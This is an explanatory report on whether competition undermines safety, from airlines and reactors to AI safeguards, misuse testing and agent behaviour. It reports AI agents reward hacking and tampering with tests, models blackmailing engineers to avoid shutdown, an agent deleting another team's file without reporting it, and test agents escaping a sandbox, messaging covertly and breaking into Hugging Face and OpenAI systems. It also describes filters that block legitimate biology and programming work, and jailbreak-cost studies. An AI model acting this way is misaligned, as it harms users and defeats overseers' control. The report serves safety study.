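Rose measured profits rather than competition, and airlines can compete without becoming poor. The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. The Cato Institute, a pro-market think tank, reports that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year under regulation to 3.8 after it ended. That doesn't prove that competition helped, because Rose estimates that the accident rate fell by about 7% a year over the whole period. The government also kept regulating safety after it stopped regulating prices.

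A later study of 133 American airlines complicates the link between profits and safety. According to BYU, a university in Utah, its researcher Madsen found that airlines are safest when their finances are much better or much worse than in the recent past. On this account, airlines are least safe when they are close to a financial target and small savings could decide whether they reach it.

Nuclear power is a better test of competition, because about half of American reactors moved into competitive electricity markets around 2000 while the rest stayed under price regulation. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two groups before and after the change and found that safety improved at the reactors that had to compete. Hausman suggests this is because an unsafe reactor may have to shut down, which is very expensive for an owner who sells power at market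 prices.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. It is safer to conclude that competition didn't make the reactors noticeably more dangerous. Even this conclusion covers only minor events, because nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown from a record without one. Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and that owners' limited liability for a catastrophe gives them too little reason to prevent one.

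English hospitals have competed under two sets of rules, with opposite results. In the 1990s they competed mainly on price, and patients had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage's *Competition and quality* (2008) found that competition shortened waiting times, which people could see, but was associated with more deaths after heart attacks, which they couldn't easily compare. In 2006 the health service let patients choose among hospitals, gave them more information and paid hospitals fixed prices. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found that heart attack survival was afterwards 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least.

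Evidence on factory workers' safety is more mixed. Islam, Loriot and Rahman (2025), in *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, found that American firms broke more safety rules after cuts in import tariffs suddenly increased competition. Mao, whose research Temple University (2025) describes, found that Chinese imports raised injury rates and reduced spending on safety. But Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found lower injury rates in industries with more import competition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes another study based on tariff cuts, which found that competition reduced misconduct. The effect of competition on safety evidently varies across firms and measures.

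### Volkswagen and Boeing

People who expect AI companies to cut corners often cite two scandals. Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the pollution controls. Some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, according to AEI, an American think tank. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, attributes the crashes to flight control system flaws that managers knew about and played down. The site, which argues that no company can build superintelligence safely with today's methods, points out that both firms are still giants in their industries.

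The two cases show that reckless companies don't always fail, and that companies can be reckless despite a famous brand and a government regulator. They can't show that competition usually leads to recklessness, because people chose them as examples after things had gone wrong. Finding out how common recklessness is would also require counting the companies that behaved well under similar pressure.

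Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes a study of carmakers by Hu and Chopra, who used roadside measurements of 288,350 vehicles in Europe from 2000 to 2012. They estimated that stronger competition made cheating more likely. Tighter standards had an even larger effect, and each 1% of tightening raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%. Buyers couldn't check a car's emissions but could easily notice a weak engine or a high price. Chopra concluded that stricter standards can backfire unless regulators get better at catching cheats.

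### What makes safety pay, and whether AI has it

Safety held up best under competition where customers could see failures and suffered from them themselves. Some AI accidents meet both conditions. If an AI agent damages a company's files, the company will notice and may change supplier. But customers can't judge the risk of rare disasters, and misuse mostly hurts other people. Repeat business doesn't solve this problem, since the hope of keeping customers made New York's testing stations lenient.

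A failure can also cost the company directly, as a shutdown costs the owner of a reactor. Accidents can be expensive for AI developers too: OpenAI had to pause training after the Hugging Face breach. Misuse may cost a developer much less, unless courts make it pay. In a theoretical model by Chen and Hua (2017), concern for reputation and partial legal liability can together lead firms to invest in safety. When competing products become more alike, a good reputation is worth less to a firm, so the law has to make firms pay for more of the damage. If customers see the leading AI models as near substitutes, AI developers may also need to face greater liability.

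Inspectors helped where they could recognise danger and stop it. Transparency laws for AI, like those in California, New York and Illinois, are much weaker than the power to close a reactor. An AI inspector would also have a harder job, because a model's danger is so hard to measure. Driverless cars are an exception, since they crash in public and regulators can take them off the road.

Market pressure is therefore more likely to help a responsible developer prevent accidents that hurt its customers than to help it prevent misuse or very rare disasters. The pressure to cut corners may also be strongest on companies other than the leader. In New York, the newest stations responded most to competition, and among airlines, the link between low profits and accidents was strongest for smaller carriers. If AI follows the same pattern, a leading developer could stay careful while its weaker rivals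 did not.

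## Tests of safeguards against deliberate misuse

A developer that resists the pressure to cut corners still needs safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to get past them. With a closed model, companies and governments can test this by asking skilled people to attack the model and recording how often the attacks succeed and how long they take.

### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help with a biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse, and it refuses most such requests. If the wording gets past that training, a classifier may still stop the request. This smaller AI system scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Developers run classifiers on the user's message, on the model's answer as it is written, or on both together. When the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the answer or hands the request to a weaker model.

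Safeguards can be stricter for some users than for others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that the company considers risky. Anthropic relaxes its safeguards for customers it has vetted. In June 2026 it released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strict filters, and to a small group of trusted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer filters.

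The last layer is monitoring past use and banning abusers. This requires keeping records, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, which some customers may dislike. Developers can also repair the filters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

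### Anthropic's classifier studies

Anthropic's tests are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical warfare agents. Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made them hard to use in a commercial product.

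In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both drawbacks. They paid red-teamers to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

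The team tested four designs. The first, an older one, scored requests and answers separately. The second scored each answer together with the request that produced it. The third ran a light first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to a classifier that needs more computation. In the fourth, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of it.

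| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost compared with the older design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and answer scored together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final design, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final design. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak, which the study defined as one that worked on all eight questions. They had found four universal jailbreaks against the older design, after an average of 27 hours each.

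The evidence that the final design is harder to break than the older one is weaker than it appears from the table. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. Paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the payment programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

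The fall in cost is much clearer. If the older design in this comparison added about 23% to the cost of running a model, as the original did, the final one adds less than 1%. An increase that small would hardly make a company fall behind its competitors.

### What a second check adds

If a filter stops 99.9% of 10,000 harmful attempts, 10 get through. If a second check independently catches 90% of those, 1 remains.

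How low an attack's success rate must be depends on the harm. A fraudster who needs thousands of convincing messages gets almost nothing from one success, but someone who wants a single dangerous piece of information may need only one. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

Banning accounts limits how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, an account that the developer closes after 100 attempts has only about a 1% chance of a success, though this is little use if the attacker can easily open another. Someone building a weapon also needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them may not be worth much. Testers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful requests.

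The arithmetic also holds only if the two checks fail independently, and they often don't. The 10 requests that get past the filter are likely to be the best disguised of the 10,000, and a second check trained on similar examples may miss them for the same reason. If it catches only 30% of them instead of 90%, 7 get through instead of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different safeguards gave to about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe, although all had been trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. So a developer gains more by adding a different kind of check than by adding another of the same kind.

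Even for a good combination of checks, tests have shown only that it can stop attacks people had already devised. A live attacker can search for a request that gets past every check, then reuse or share it. The percentage of attacks blocked is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. A better measure is how much work it takes to find an attack that succeeds.

### Hours and dollars

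The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has experts pose as attackers and times them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the effort required was growing. For two leading systems released six months apart, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier one, which had a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours on the later one, which required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

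That fortyfold increase comes from comparing two systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting answers to biological misuse requests took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences, and on which models and subjects it chooses to defend.

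Testers were still getting past safeguards in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT at the time.

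OpenAI has since strengthened the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI ran these tests itself, using attacks it already knew about, the results are stronger evidence that refusals have improved than that the model is safe.

Company figures like these are hard to compare because each company uses its own attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI describes running the same test on four leading models. Its researchers took publicly known jailbreaks, added some of their own and combined them automatically. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* puts the number of combined attacks at roughly 1,500. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would pay to find a universal jailbreak,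 which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |

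The $14,000 estimate is for this particular search, and a more skilled attacker might pay less. FAR.AI deliberately left out attackers who learn from each refusal and try again. It also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. A cost of $14,000 would stop many lone amateurs but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

The gap between the developers is more informative than any single price. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. If so, the weaker models fell short because their developers had done less, and a responsible developer can make its own model much harder to abuse. But an attacker can choose among all four models, so the price is $58 for anything the weakest one can do, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend.

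### The cost of refusing the wrong people

A developer can make almost any filter stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. This stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

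Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter refuses more harmless requests than attacks. The final design in Anthropic's study refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in every million. If 10 of the million were attacks and the filter caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals (98%) would be mistakes.

A biologist may also run into these mistakes all day, while a novelist may never see one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions sent to a weaker model, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it introduced a better filter, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then answer people's questions about their lab results, but it still did not answer questions about professional virology, toxicology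 or drug development.

The filters also lowered the model's scores relative to its rivals' in independent tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On a test of agents, it was one percentage point behind GPT-5.5 on the tasks it handled itself, and two points behind with diverted tasks included.

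A customer whose request is refused can switch to a competitor, as New York drivers switched testing stations when their cars failed an emissions test. The developer sees the complaints and cancelled subscriptions but rarely sees the attacks that a looser filter would have allowed. A company that sets its filters by what it can measure will therefore tend to make them too permissive, especially when a rival's model is nearly as good and refuses less.

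Better filters ease this conflict. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than its less capable model Opus 5. Vetting users also helps, because a company can give a verified biologist access to abilities without opening them to everyone. But making safeguards more precise takes skilled staff who could otherwise build products. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

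### What a successful jailbreak is worth

The difficulty of getting past a safeguard is separate from what an attacker gains by doing so. A jailbreak that took months to find may yield only what a search engine would have shown. For jailbreaks that help with hacking, Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that separately rates how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores zero overall, regardless of its other ratings.

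Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms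 during ordinary programming.

By this account, Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales over a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in people believing this, and outsiders don't always accept its judgement of what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes an earlier case in which a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch and Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

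### Trials of added ability

The most direct way to measure how much an AI model adds to people's abilities is to give some people the model, give others only the internet, and compare their results. The UK AI Security Institute did this with people who had no scientific background, asking them to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9.

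Odds differ from probabilities, so odds 4.7 times as high don't mean a success rate 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have. If only 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 20%, which is still a large effect.

The institute scored the plans against a checklist and confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of AI-written plans could work. But a feasible plan is far from enough to make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The institute reports that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation is weak evidence that the model helped, since the most determined people may have used it more.

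Developers have acted on less certain evidence than this. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged, based on many tests rather than a single trial, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

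In cybersecurity, testers often measure what a model can do alone, which makes sense because an agent can carry out much of an attack without a skilled person. The institute found that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, though Digital Watch notes that these simulations had no active defenders. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

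Filters can keep most of this added ability from people who don't bypass them. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was far better than the older Opus 4.8 at developing attacks on software. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter filters, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters sent hacking requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

The workarounds people needed to get past the filters also used to make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. This loss is shrinking as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* describes tests of 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its performance on average, but the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced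 the performance of the most capable models.

An attacker who breaks the safeguards on a leading model gains access to nearly all of its abilities, including some that weaker models lack. That is the best argument for a leading developer to spend heavily on safeguards even when a rival's can be broken for $58. The protection is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given ability has been falling quickly. The UK AI Security Institute argues that the delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to use the same abilities before attackers can get them cheaply.

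## Tests of whether models act as their developers intend

A filter that stops attackers does little to prevent an agent from causing harm while doing an ordinary job for an honest user. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Faisal describes one such case from tests by the security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in file storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

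### How training can reward the wrong thing

When ordinary software fails, someone can usually find the faulty instruction and correct it, but nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a method for training agents, the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test, and its score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants.

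Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that can sort any list, but the grader checks it on only three. A program that stores the three right answers gets full marks. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such solutions. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, agents still often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work or tamper with the tests themselves. Some do so even when their written reasoning mentions an instruction not to.

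For training to favour honest work, a grader must catch a larger share of cheats on harder tasks. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and a cheat succeeds unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability c. If success scores 1 and anything else scores 0, honest attempts average p and cheats average 1 − c, so training favours honest work only when c is greater than 1 − p. The grader needs to catch more than 10% of cheats if the model can do the task honestly 90% of the time, and more than 90% if the model can do it only 10% of the time.

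Subtracting a point for each cheat caught would lower that last figure to 45%. But a developer can penalise only the cheats its grader detects, so the cheats that remain after training tend to be ones it misses.

Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

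Tests support the second half of that worry better than the forecast. A model that fakes a programming result is still far from one that seizes power. But some evidence suggests the problem can spread. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### What better training can change

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause in Claude 4 was a gap in its safety training, rather than a reward for doing the wrong thing. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, so it gave the model little guidance on using tools as an agent. The model then fell back on patterns from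 its earlier training text, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AI.

The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Before any remedy, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the amounts of training in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
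|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also giving ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on advice cut the misbehaviour almost to zero with a small fraction of the text, even though that text never showed an AI facing a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of runs.

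Training on dilemmas like those in the tests was inefficient and, worse, improved scores on those tests without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in those audits. Anthropic had used this kind of training on its product Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A developer that trains on its own test can therefore stop the test from detecting a problem that mostly remains.

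An example of good behaviour is compatible with many different motives. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The two models could still end up with different values. Training examples that explain the reasons for good behaviour narrow down what a model might learn from them.

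Even so, Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. They also worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models and can't say whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These conclusions are more credible because Anthropic would have reason to prefer the opposite.

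### How often different companies' agents cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of models that doesn't depend on developers' own tests. Researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and counted how often each model cheated by tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary it should have respected. The table gives some results from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it.

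| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

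OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. The exact order among the models that cheated least means little, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the models that cheated least and most is far too large to be chance.

Differences between developers explain only part of the variation in cheating rates. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which covers most of the table's range, and Anthropic's rate fell by more than two thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular model.

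A more capable model might cheat less, because it can do more tasks honestly and so has less to gain from cheating, or it might cheat more, because it can find more loopholes. In Gray Swan's results, some of the strongest models cheat least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the loopholes mattered most. Capability may reduce cheating, or the companies with the best models may also train them more carefully, and a league table can't separate these explanations.

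Experiments that change only the training of a given model are better evidence. Kutasov and colleagues cut one model's rate of blackmail and sabotage from 22% to about 1% by changing a small part of its training, and greater capability can't explain that drop. Cheating may respond differently, though. The UK AI Security Institute studied cheating in tests of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's conclusion that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour, and that raw capability isn't the only cause. A developer's choices therefore probably account for a good part of the differences, but nobody has measured how much.

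Being careful needn't put a developer at a disadvantage when customers can see the failures it prevents, such as deleted files. Cheating by a model is often harder to see, since a customer may accept a program that passes its tests and discover the fault months later. Published comparisons make such faults more visible. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

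Companies may instead learn to do well on whatever the tracker measures. Gray Swan makes this harder by keeping its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It also funds its public tests itself, though it sells private ones to AI developers. Rankings vary by hazard. InternetUA reports that two Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, with a 2.3% and a 2.5% chance of following them within 15 attacks. Google's developers seem to have put more effort into preventing this than into preventing cheating, or to have had more success at it.

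### What a good score leaves open

A low reported rate of cheating may partly reflect how hard the testers looked. An audit by NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a widely used hacking benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) later audited 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's own files. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Different models and test conditions may explain some of the gap between the audits.

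Agents cheated less when told not to. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the testing system. Four models cheated more after a warning, but that could be chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

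Reviewers also miss some cases. UK AISI used an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats its counts as minimum estimates because the monitor overlooks some misbehavior. A model's written reasoning often helps reviewers. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from four developers on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification for the shortcut. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

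Tests can miss rare failures even if the reviewer catches every failure that occurs in them. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but customers who gave the agent a million tasks would see about 100 failures. A developer can run more tests, but only of situations it has thought of, and small changes to a situation can affect how a model behaves. For example, in one of Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

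Testers may also check agents individually even though customers run them in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

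In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If cheating also spreads between different companies' models, a careful developer's agent could pick it up from a careless developer's. Its low rate of cheating when tested alone would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in a customer's team of agents from several companies.

The hardest problem is that a model may be able to detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model could learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. If training penalises bad behaviour only in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations. It would then score the same as a model that always behaves well.

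Developers can disguise tests as real work, but published tests may end up in the text that later models are trained on. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 partly because both had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training data could not have included it.

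## Accidents on record

A safety test can cause an accident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, some of its agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to exploit the weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone without internet access. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,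 and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attackers ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in teams.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took passwords, digital keys and some private data, and used other people's accounts on several outside services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. That limited the harm, because tampering could have affected everyone who downloaded them.

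The agents also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored OpenAI's security.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents began leaving one another notes during training in May, when one asked whether anyone had a file it needed. OpenAI had three chances to notice this before the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

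| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
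| 5 July | After a server crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server and closed the known holes, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it on 21 July |

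The staff who responded in June knew that agents were using a message board, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not. The leaders treated the crash as a security problem and found and repaired the holes. That usually keeps an intruder out, but these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI launched more of them two days later. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board existed, so wiping the board didn't remove what the model had learned from it.

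Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI took a week to find out (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's defenders used open-weight models in their investigation.

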